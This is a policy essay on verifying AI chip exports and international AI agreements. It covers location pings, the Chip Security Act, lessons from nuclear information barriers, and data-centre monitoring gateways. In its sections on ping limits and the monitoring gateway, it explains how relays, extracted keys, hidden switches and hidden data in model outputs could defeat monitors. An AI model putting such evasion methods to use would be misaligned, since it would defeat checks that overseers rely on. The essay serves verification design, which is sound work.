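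American authorities have tried hiding tracking devices in shipments of servers that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). These devices can track only the shipments that someone has chosen to put them in. Location verification would use the chip itself, and could in principle cover every chip an American company exports.

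### How a ping locates a chip

Researchers have concentrated on timing rather than GPS, whose signals are easy to fake and often fail to penetrate the walls of data centres. An advanced AI chip contains a secret key with which it can prove its identity. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a short message, or ping. The chip signs its reply with the key, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

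Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most about 100 kilometres of fibre between the server and the chip. (Radio waves in air are about half again as fast, so a cautious verifier would allow 150.)

Suppose an American company sells chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore times their replies. A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away by fibre. It can't be in Shenzhen, where vendors have openly sold restricted chips, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore and a reply over fibre from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

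A slow reply proves much less. If the chip takes 40 milliseconds to reply, it may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Malaysia behind a congested network. Pings can clear a chip of suspicion but cannot prove that anyone smuggled it, which is one reason to follow them up with inspections.

Several servers can narrow down the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. In an experiment reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), round-trip times ruled out 9 of 11 false locations around the world and were consistent with the true one. One of the 169 probes that responded recorded an impossible time of less than a millisecond from a supposedly distant place, because its registered location was wrong. The software discarded that reading because it was inconsistent with the others. It matters who runs the probes, because this check would fail if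 one party ran most of them and deliberately misstated their positions.

The method is fairly cheap. Transformer cites estimates of less than a million dollars for the software update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 new servers, at about $25,000 per server per year. Researchers have demonstrated a simple version on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia is developing its own version, which would use servers that Nvidia runs.

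### What a ping does not show

A smuggler could leave a small computer at the approved site to pass each ping on to the real chip somewhere else. The detour delays the reply, which should expose the smuggler, but the verifier must allow for the slowest replies from honest owners. Each extra millisecond allowed lets the smuggler keep the chip about 100 kilometres farther away. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to check chips over mobile phone networks, shows how large this allowance can be. Without any relay, replies over an ordinary 5G connection took between about 27 and 57 milliseconds. A limit that accepted the slowest of these would leave 30 milliseconds to spare on the fastest, enough to hide a chip some 3,000 kilometres away. Response times over wired connections in a data centre usually vary less, but the verifier still has to choose between missing some smugglers and suspecting some honest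 owners.

A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key would not need the detour, because a cheap computer at the approved site could use the key to sign replies in place of the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising chips by small physical differences instead of by a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

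Pings also don't reveal what a chip is computing or for whom. A chip in Malaysia can answer every ping correctly while a company in China rents it over the internet. A switched-off chip doesn't answer, whether it is in a smuggler's crate or awaiting repair. Servers will ping only the chips on their lists, so they will miss others, such as those made by Huawei.

A ping reveals neither the chip's exact position nor the data it is processing, so it is much less intrusive for the owner than a human inspector. The list of chips is more revealing, because a government that knows who owns every advanced chip abroad, and roughly where each one is, has a good picture of other countries' AI capacity.

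CSET compared pings with other ways to locate chips, including video inspections and inventory software, and concluded that pings followed by physical inspections would work best. It expects pings to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* is more sceptical, arguing that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers whose owners and uses are hard to establish from outside.

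### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced it in the House. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. In July, the White House also called on the government to explore the idea in its AI Action Plan.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, later called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that of course they could track the chips. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. In December 2025 it had announced a tool that lets customers monitor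 their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in.

The bill became looser as it moved through Congress. A July 2025 draft, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), replaced the 180 days with a year. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 made location pings only one of several permitted methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that another permitted method, "periodic" inspections, need not be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could bring chips back in time for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and the detection formula fails for the same reason when a violator knows the schedule.

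In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding a revised text to the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism could be

- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
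- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that the Secretary considers reliable
- pings from a trusted landmark server
- any other method that gives the Secretary enough confidence.

The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, keep a register of every exported chip with its location and user, and waive the rules if they harmed American competitiveness. The amendment does not cover chips inside the United States or direct the Secretary to require location checks that need hardware changes.

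It also does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Companies would still be free to build a kill switch, and the amendment leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers intact. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, therefore goes too far in describing similar wording as an explicit ban on such features.

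By July 2026 congressional leaders planned to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The defence bill's text, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), though these may differ in detail from the June amendment. The bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, since pings cannot detect such access. On 8 December the bill was not yet law,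 and the House expected to vote as early as that week.

### China's summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, while the Chip Security Act was still at an early stage, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for a device's maker or someone else to get into it. The H20 was a less powerful chip that the US government had recently allowed Nvidia to sell to China again.

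The regulator gave its reasons in a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, that American experts had described the technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature, and that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had come to light. It described no test of the H20 and no backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

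A summons can lead to a penalty under Chinese law, though it is not one itself. In 2023 the regulator found that Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a security review, and some Chinese companies had to remove its products. Ten days before the Nvidia summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested Chinese chips for sensitive posts.

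The Chinese authorities treated tracking and remote shutdown as one danger. A chip can answer pings without any mechanism for disabling it, but their suspicion had some basis in American research proposals. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the American think tank IAPS, suggested that regulators might one day lock down or slow chips in forbidden places. *5G CATS* goes further. If a chip misses a check, it stops computing until it passes the next one. Its designers chose this over erasing the chip's key, which would have permanently disabled compliant chips with slow connections.

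Chip tracking also faces security objections unrelated to China. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature gives attackers another way into the systems that use the chip, including those of the United States and its allies.

China's later response was broader. When the three chip bills moved towards the defence bill in July 2026, its embassy in Washington accused the United States of politicising trade and disrupting global supply chains. In the remarks quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), the embassy objected to the bills as a group and did not mention tracking.

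### The checklist applied

The table sets the US approach, based mainly on the June amendment, beside what a reciprocal agreement would need.

| Question | US chip tracking | A reciprocal agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the monitors watch? | Foreign owners of American AI chips | Large owners of AI chips in both countries, whoever made the chips |
| Who collects the evidence? | Chip companies, approved firms or US officials | Both parties, or a body they share |
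| Who analyses it? | Chip companies and the Commerce Department | Both parties, using the same replies |
| Who makes the equipment? | Nvidia and other American designers | Chip makers on both sides, subject to checks by the other |
| Who holds the data? | The Commerce Department, if it keeps a register | Both parties, or a body they share |
| Who knows how the tools work? | The designers, and US officials with access to classified reports | Experts from both sides |
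| Who can switch the tools off? | The chip designer and whoever runs the servers | Neither party alone |

Every row of the middle column except the first contains an American name. CSET recommends that a third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security would certify that party. China would have little reason to regard such a company as independent of the US government, even if it were independent of Nvidia.

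### Two readings of the same law

Supporters can answer that the checklist is the wrong test, because the Chip Security Act is meant to enforce export controls and nobody meant it to be reciprocal. A seller may attach conditions to a sale, and a government may check whether smugglers are breaking its laws. China has accepted no limits and been promised none, so there is no verification regime whose neutrality could be judged. The June amendment fits this reading well because it leaves out chips in the United States and allows different rules for different buyers. That would disqualify a verification body but is normal in customs enforcement.

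A critic may accept all of this and still worry about the precedent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes the same pings for treaties, with chips that locate themselves by timing signals from servers around the world. Rehman hopes that the Commerce Department's register of exported chips could later help to verify a treaty. But if the United States first uses the technology to deny China chips, and keeps all the records in Washington, China may be less willing to accept it in an agreement.

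The two readings are compatible, since one concerns the law's purpose and the other its effect. The law's wording settles the first, but the evidence for the second is weaker. The H20 summons shows that a proposal for tracking was enough to provoke a public accusation before Congress had passed anything. But China had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese scepticism about the chip had grown after American officials said selling it could slow Huawei's growth. If the Chinese government wants companies to buy from Huawei, rumours about Nvidia are useful to it whether or not it believes them.

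China's reactions to other measures would help to separate these explanations. If it objected to tracking but tolerated other conditions on chip sales, that would suggest that the precedent is doing damage. The 2026 statement is slight evidence against this, since China complains in it about export controls in general. A better test would be to offer China the same pings on equal terms, with American chips included and China receiving the results. If China accepted, that would show it had objected to the one-sidedness. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because China might distrust American chips whatever the terms, or might not want limits on its AI. Shih and colleagues, the group of Chinese and Western researchers, include checks built into computing infrastructure among their options, so at least some Chinese experts don't regard the technology as unacceptable in itself.

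On present evidence, the precedent is a real risk but probably not a decisive one. Washington could reduce the risk with little effort by publishing how the checks work and turning the clause on kill switches into an actual ban.

### What a reciprocal version would change

Verifying a reciprocal AI treaty would require locating chips more precisely than export enforcement does. Export officials need to know whether a chip is outside China, and an error of a few hundred kilometres often makes no difference. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to check whether a chip is in the data centre where its owner declared it. Pings cannot distinguish between two buildings in the same city, so inspectors would have to count the chips on site. Pings would mainly be useful for detecting whether chips had moved a long way since the last visit.

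Each party could run a landmark server near every declared site and receive the same signed replies. If American and Chinese servers both timed replies from a chip in Inner Mongolia at 2 milliseconds, neither government could easily claim that the chip was elsewhere. If their timings differed, they would know which measurement to investigate. Under current American plans, a Chinese company would have to rely on American records to show what had happened to a missing chip, whether it had lost track of the chip or smuggled it.

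The parties would also need a complete list of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests they could add location features to new chips at the few factories that make them. For chips already in use, they would depend on owners' reports, intelligence and whistleblowers, which are less reliable. If better security required new chips, development would take at least two years, partly because each side would need to be confident that the other had not planted a backdoor. A separate device attached to existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Either approach may require the two sides to design hardware together.

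The United States would see the largest change. Most of the world's AI computing power is there, so American data centres would receive most of the pings, including some from Chinese servers. American companies would have to give a list of their chips and their locations to a Chinese agency, or to a body in which China had a say. The June amendment does not cover any of those chips.

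## Building instruments that both sides can trust

Suppose a state agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead and presents a sealed container that it says holds one. A foreign inspector checks the container with a radiation detector and needs to know that the readings are accurate. But a full radiation measurement would expose details of the warhead's design, so the host needs to know that the detector reveals only what is needed to check the claim. Inspecting data centres raises the same problem, because it could expose secret AI models and code.

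Weapons laboratories have worked for decades on instruments that both sides can trust. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, distinguishes the two sides' checks. Authentication is the inspector's check that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has altered it. Certification is the host's check that it reveals nothing sensitive. Both checks are easier if the device is simple and each side can read all its software. But they can conflict, for example when an inspector would like to open the device after using it and its memory may still contain the host's secrets.

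### Who supplies the equipment

Inspectors would rather bring their own detector, which they can build and test at home. The host then has to worry that the detector contains a hidden transmitter or stores data the inspectors might recover later. The host can test the detector for radio signals and sound, and can refuse to give it back. But a host that keeps the detector can alter it before the next visit.

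If the host supplies the detector, the host's secrets are safer, but the inspectors have less reason to trust its readings. Tolk warns of a "hidden switch", a feature that makes a device work correctly during tests and give false results in real use. The trigger might be a date or a sequence of button presses. Performance tests cannot find such a switch, because the device passes them.

Buying on the open market avoids some of this, especially if the buyer stays anonymous and the seller does not know which device to sabotage. American laboratories tried commercial parts in a plutonium detector built between 2005 and 2008. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) concludes that the parts made the detector easier to build but harder to authenticate. It ran on Windows and started from a disc holding about 400 megabytes, whereas an earlier American system's software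 would have fitted on a floppy disk. Commercial products also have functions inspectors do not need but still have to check, and manufacturers rarely publish the full design.

The remaining option is for both sides to design the device together. Each then knows what should be inside and can build its own copy for comparison. This takes years, and either side might slip in a flaw that the other's experts overlook. The side with weaker experts is more likely to miss such a flaw, so joint design alone does not fix unequal monitoring.

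### Inside an information barrier

Inspectors can protect a secret by taking only crude measurements. Under the 1987 missile treaty, they used neutron emissions to distinguish missile types, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). An information barrier permits a much more detailed measurement because it shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

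In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated one to a Russian delegation, using plutonium samples and a component of an American nuclear weapon. White's account of the system shows how it worked:

1. The host puts the container in the apparatus, and the operators set a switch for a classified object.
2. Two detectors record gamma rays and a third counts neutrons. A mechanical shutter keeps the gamma count steady whatever the source, since a quick measurement would reveal that the source was strong.
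3. A separate small computer for each type of measurement works out results such as the mass of plutonium.
4. Another computer compares these results with agreed thresholds and passes only yes or no to the display outside.
5. If anyone opens the casing or loads a classified object incorrectly, the system cuts its own power, which wipes the memory.

The Russians saw six answers after about an hour, including whether the object contained more than 500 grams of plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether the object was roughly symmetrical. They did not learn the actual mass or shape.

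### The Trilateral Initiative

The Los Alamos demonstration drew on work that the United States, Russia and the IAEA had begun in 1996. The two governments wanted to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in classified form. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they needed a new system because the IAEA had designed its normal safeguards for peaceful material.

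The Americans showed a first prototype in June 1999. Red and green lights showed whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a set amount. The prototype was meant to stimulate discussion, and neither side had cleared it for use on real weapons material. For the system shown in 2000, the United States completed its own certification and wrote documentation as if Russia were going to authenticate it. The two countries later designed another version together. Russia built it, certified it for use at a Russian facility and demonstrated it at Sarov in 2009.

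By then the initiative had been over for seven years. The three parties had drafted a model agreement, but by 2002 new governments in Washington and Moscow had concluded that the work had succeeded and decided to stop, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. The engineers had shown that a barrier could protect the host, but they had more to do before a suspicious inspector could rely on it. White reports that the hosts certified the systems of 2000 and 2009, and describes no case in which the other side completed its authentication.

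### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began working on the inspector's side of the problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so the two teams could not use anything that revealed how a warhead works. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a battery-powered box connected to a gamma-ray detector. A green light meant the declared material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The box then deleted its data. Each country built a copy from the joint design. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and could take the removed one away to examine it.

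The teams tested the boxes in June 2009 in an exercise where they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and Britain sent the inspectors. The inspectors used the barrier four times, got a green light each time, and reported high confidence that they had followed the bomb from start to finish.

The inspectors had trusted the host a good deal. The host supplied all the equipment in the high-security area, and nobody authenticated it during the exercise. But the inspectors did add glitter, set at random in glue, to the host's seals, and they photographed it so that they would notice if anyone replaced a seal. The host's supervision also had gaps, because the inspectors at times outnumbered its staff and some could have taken measurements unsupervised.

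A second exercise, in December 2010, was less friendly. Britain played the host at its own Atomic Weapons Establishment, with instructions to put security first. The Norwegian inspectors met their objectives but had little confidence in the results, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012). They had no plans of the building and few details of the container, so they could not judge whether the host could fool even a sound detector placed there.

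The teams tested the box on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and improved its accuracy afterwards. They also wrote its software in two programming languages to find out which version was easier to authenticate. But Norway and the United Kingdom still called it a research tool in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) and expected it to be difficult to use in real inspections. In *Disarmament Verification* (2016), Reistad wrote that researchers had explored only a few approaches and had few places to test them.

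The teams called the largest gap the initialization problem. A green light shows that a container holds the right sort of plutonium, but not that it holds a warhead, so a host could keep the warhead and present a lump of plutonium instead. Britain and the United States can test their methods on real warheads because a 1958 agreement lets them share classified weapons information (U.S. Department of Energy, 2017), but rivals have no such agreement.

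### Choosing devices at random

In the 2010 exercise, the host insisted on supplying the equipment but let the inspectors choose items at random, which the teams thought partly made up for the disadvantage. Suppose the host delivers ten identical detectors. The inspectors pick five at random, take them apart and compare them with a copy they trust, then use one of the other five.

If the host has altered one detector, the inspectors have a 50% chance of picking it. If it has altered two, there are 252 ways to pick five detectors from ten, and 56 of them miss both. The inspectors therefore catch at least one with probability

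1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%

A 50% chance of being caught may be enough to deter the host from altering a detector, because the host gains only if the alteration goes unnoticed and the inspectors then happen to use that detector.

| Detectors altered | Inspectors find at least one | An altered detector escapes and is used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

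The host's best chance of success is therefore one in ten. A host can use the same method on detectors that the inspectors bring.

The figures hold only if the examiners recognise an alteration whenever they see it. If they notice it only 60% of the time, their chance of catching a single altered detector falls from 50% to 30%. Random selection also does not help against a flaw in the shared design, which would be in all ten detectors and in the trusted copy. The examination has to come before the measurement because, as Tolk notes, inspectors cannot take a device away for study once it has measured something secret.

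### Filterability

Daley recommends filterability, the separation of information about compliance from other secrets. An information barrier attempts this on a small scale. Filterability covers all the cooperative monitoring under an agreement, including what the monitors keep and pass on, so it is broader than demonstrable control over a single tool. Daley wants the technical body to state what each method could reveal, test the method against repeated questions and combinations of data, limit how long anyone keeps the results, and give the watched party records it can audit.

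Inspectors can work out a secret quantity from yes-or-no answers if they may choose a new threshold for each question. Suppose a container holds between 0 and 4 kilograms of plutonium. The inspectors ask whether it holds more than 2 kilograms, then more than 1 or 3 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After ten answers they know the mass to within 4 grams. The parties can prevent this by fixing the threshold in advance. It is harder to prevent inspectors from combining individually harmless answers to different questions, a problem that also worried the hosts in the 2009 exercise.

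It is also hard to prove that a barrier has no leaks. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that radiation spectra contain so much data that it is hard to show they hold no secrets. It proposes a physical method that does not use the digital recording equipment of earlier systems, which the parties would otherwise have to authenticate.

For AI, Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He says we can only conjecture whether filterability could hold against a state trying to extract secrets from a whole monitoring system.

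### Designs for monitoring data centres

At a data centre, the host is the operator and its government, and the inspector is the other party's agency or a verification body. The main designs require the two sides to trust different things.

| Design | The inspector has to trust | The host has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | The chips' designer and manufacturer | That the same companies added no way to leak data or disable the chips |
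| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | That the devices see all the traffic | That they pass on only the agreed result |
| Power meters and other sensors | The meters, and the computers that recheck the work | That those computers do not leak its models or code |
| Limits on connections between chips | That nobody rewires the chips between visits | Inspectors inside the building |
| A shared data centre for checking | Its chips, software and guards | The same chips, software and guards |

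The first three are the technical sources of evidence that Baker and colleagues listed in their working paper for RAND, an American research institute. Features in the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, but they depend on suppliers whom one side may not trust, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Separate devices can work with existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips.

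The sensors measure a data centre's activity so that it can be compared with what the operator has declared. Suppose an operator declares jobs that should use 60% of the data centre's capacity. If the chips appear from power readings to be running at 95%, more than a third of the activity is unexplained. Researchers would first have to learn how much power a truthfully declared job should use, and how to recognise false jobs that an operator has invented to explain the extra activity.

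The connection limits come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but allow the group only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry text answers to customers, but not the far larger amount of data needed to train a model across many such groups. Like the neutron equipment for missiles, this method is crude and reveals little. Inspectors need regular access to the building but never see the operator's code.

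The same source describes a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could check the chip's memory against the declared work or restrict which other chips it can connect to. A sealed enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. This would reassure an inspector, but the host would have to accept a device that can disable its computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

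*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes putting simple, verification-only hardware in ordinary data centres and running the checks in a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The whole of this second data centre would serve as an information barrier, taking in the operator's secret records and releasing only an answer on compliance. This concentrates the problem of trust in one place, where it is practical for the parties to examine everything closely, but a single successful act of sabotage there could compromise every check.

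Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread a large training run over many small data centres with little loss, and that armed forces will use AI for secret work that a treaty must still cover. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then. The five-year figure is a forecast about equipment that nobody has yet tested against a determined state, so governments should not treat it as a firm date.

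### When one country designs the chips

American companies design most AI chips, which puts China at a disadvantage both when it inspects and when it is inspected. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have to rely on data from American chips about an American operator. A Chinese operator using Nvidia chips would have to trust that they did not send too much information to Washington. American inspectors would have to rely on the other side's chips only where Chinese data centres used Chinese ones, such as Huawei's.

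Taking apart a random sample of chips would help less than it does with radiation detectors. An AI chip has billions of components, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its published design among the unsolved problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites an Oxford survey from April 2026 that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A saboteur could hide a circuit in a design bought from another company, alter the chemistry of the silicon or substitute a different chip during packaging, and a software update could not repair such a chip.

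This favours separate monitoring devices over monitoring features built into the AI chips. A power meter or a device that copies network traffic has a much simpler job than an AI chip, so more countries could make one and more experts could check it.

### A gateway with no shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues go further and propose a device in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. It would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and take a fingerprint, called a hash, of everything that goes in or out. A hash is a short number calculated from the data. It changes if the data changes, but nobody can use it to reconstruct the data.

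The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the data behind them to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data match the hashes and that the declared work produces those data. If the operator has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

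A passive splitter in the optical fibre protects the operator by giving it a copy of everything that travels to the inspector. The operator can therefore see that only hashes leave, whatever the inspector's processor is doing.

To protect the inspector, the gateway removes places where an operator could hide the results of secret work. Internet traffic has spare fields that can hold almost any number, and the time between packets can also carry a code. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Since whoever chose the random numbers could hide messages in them, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side is honest.

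Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much an operator could still smuggle out. By faking hardware failures at well-chosen moments, a data centre with 200,000 chips could send about 1,000 bits a day, roughly the length of a text message. Hiding data in the AI's own answers is far more effective. Repeated runs of a model can differ slightly, so a checker has to tolerate small deviations, and an operator can exploit them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of one). If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, that gives

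200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes the worst case, in which the data centre only answers questions and the operator controls every answer. Making runs exactly repeatable solves the problem, because the checker no longer has to tolerate any deviation. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that does this for a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed.

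The gateway exists only as a design and a slow software simulation. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device. Even a perfect gateway would not stop an operator from running a forbidden job and keeping the results inside. Inspectors would also still have to guard the building, because the operator could send data out another way, such as through a hidden radio. The reverse leak that worries Daley deserves testing too, because the number of hashes may rise and fall with traffic, which would let a rival infer how busy the data centre is.

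### What rivals can safely research together

Rival governments could build such devices together before they agree on any treaty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research by the risk that working on them with a rival would make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. It finds verification methods and shared safety procedures less risky than shared computing infrastructure or tests of what AI models can do.

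Verification is well suited to joint work because a method for proving how much computing a training run used is unlikely to help anyone train a better model. The risks increase when the work requires detailed knowledge of a country's chips. Devices that work with any chip avoid much of that risk, which is another reason to keep the monitoring outside the chip. A partner might also plant a backdoor that would let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. Tolk asked for the same openness in warhead detectors, but under this proposal many more people would examine the designs.

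The British and Norwegian teams found other ways to reduce the risk, such as working with a mock bomb and exchanging roles. A similar exercise for AI could use a small data centre that holds no valuable models. Chinese engineers might try to smuggle data past the gateway while American engineers tried to catch them, and then the teams could swap roles. Each side would learn how well the device works from its own attempts to defeat it.

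Governments have done this kind of work without a treaty before. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI is changing too quickly for that pace and proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially or in each country separately. Separate tests would be easier to start, but joint tests would be more useful to the side with fewer experts, which would otherwise have to trust its rival's results.

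## Deciding who receives the data

Even when both sides trust an instrument, they have to agree on who gets its readings. If the United States and China install power meters in each other's data centres and forty other countries join the agreement, the readings could go to all 42 governments, to a few of them, or only to the inspectors. Governments that receive no readings have to trust what the inspectors report, but any government that receives all of them can search them for secrets unrelated to the agreement.

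### Four possible rules

| Access rule | Weaker states | Secrecy | Likely misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every party gets all raw data | Can check any accusation, if they have analysts | Weak, because any recipient can leak | Rivals search the data for other secrets |
| Every party gets processed results | Need few analysts, but cannot check the work | Fairly strong | Whoever processes the data leaves something out |
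| Only the verification body sees the data | Depend on the body's judgement | Strongest, if the body keeps out spies | One spy or biased official inside the body |
| Access depends on contribution | Get the least | Depends on who pays | Large contributors trade access for favours |

Secrets become harder to keep as the number of recipients grows. If each of the 42 governments had a 2% chance of leaking the readings in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be

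1 − 0.98⁴² ≈ 57%

Processed results reveal less than raw data, and a government with few analysts can use them more easily. It might learn that a data centre used a third more power than its declared work required, without seeing when the power rose and fell. But it could not check that conclusion for mistakes, because it could not repeat the calculation without the raw data.

Governments remain unequal even if only the verification body sees the data and none of them receives it. Those with their own satellites can compare the body's conclusions with their own images, which governments without satellites cannot do.

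Tying access to data to contributions gives governments a reason to pay for sensors. National technical means already work like this, because each state sees only what its own satellites collect. A verification body that adopted this rule would reproduce the inequality it was supposed to reduce. Under the nuclear test ban treaty (CTBTO, 2023), by contrast, a member that falls two years behind with its dues normally loses its vote, but the clause does not restrict its access to data.

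The parties can also use different rules for different kinds of data. A recording of an earthquake reveals much less than a log of what an AI laboratory's chips did last week.

### How the test ban network shares its data

The test ban organisation comes closest to sharing everything with every party. Its treaty entitles all parties to "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to the stored data, both raw and processed. A party can also ask for the organisation's methods for analysing the data, so it can check the analysis as well as the recordings.

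According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), 179 states have ratified the treaty, but it cannot enter into force until nine specific states, including the United States and China, also ratify it. A preparatory commission runs the network in the meantime, and all 187 states that have signed the treaty can use the data.

CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes what happens after a suspicious tremor:

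1. Stations send their recordings to Vienna, where software picks out signals and works out which ones came from the same event.
2. Member states receive automatic lists of events after one, four and six hours. Each list draws on more stations than the one before.
3. Analysts correct the results and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days.
4. If radioactive particles or gas escape, the wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station. A reviewed report follows about three days after the station collects its sample.

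The tremor shows where and when something happened, but only the radioactivity can show that an explosion was nuclear.

The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* adds services for states with few experts. A state can give the data centre its own criteria for suspicious events, and the centre will apply them automatically and free of charge. The state can also ask for a detailed expert study of an event.

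Outsiders get much less data. Governments nominate the people who may log in, according to CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*. Under the conditions CTBTO lists, researchers must sign a contract and receive only the data their study needs. No more than three people may request data under one contract, and researchers may publish their findings but not the raw recordings. At the end of 2025 there were 28 such contracts, with 60 users in 13 countries.

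This much sharing is possible because the recordings contain only a few military secrets. The network records very low-frequency sound to find nuclear explosions, but independent analysts have also detected rocket launches in those recordings, according to *Verifying Compliance* (Silverstein, 2023), a study of how states might check limits on anti-satellite weapons.

### Having access and using it

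A government gains little from a right to the data if it never uses it. In 2022 the CTBTO began a programme to help members that were not using their access. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that 13 states have since opened or revived an account, 17 have set up or re-established a national data centre, and 19 have received equipment. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, so some of these states had made little use of the network for more than two decades, despite having a right to it.

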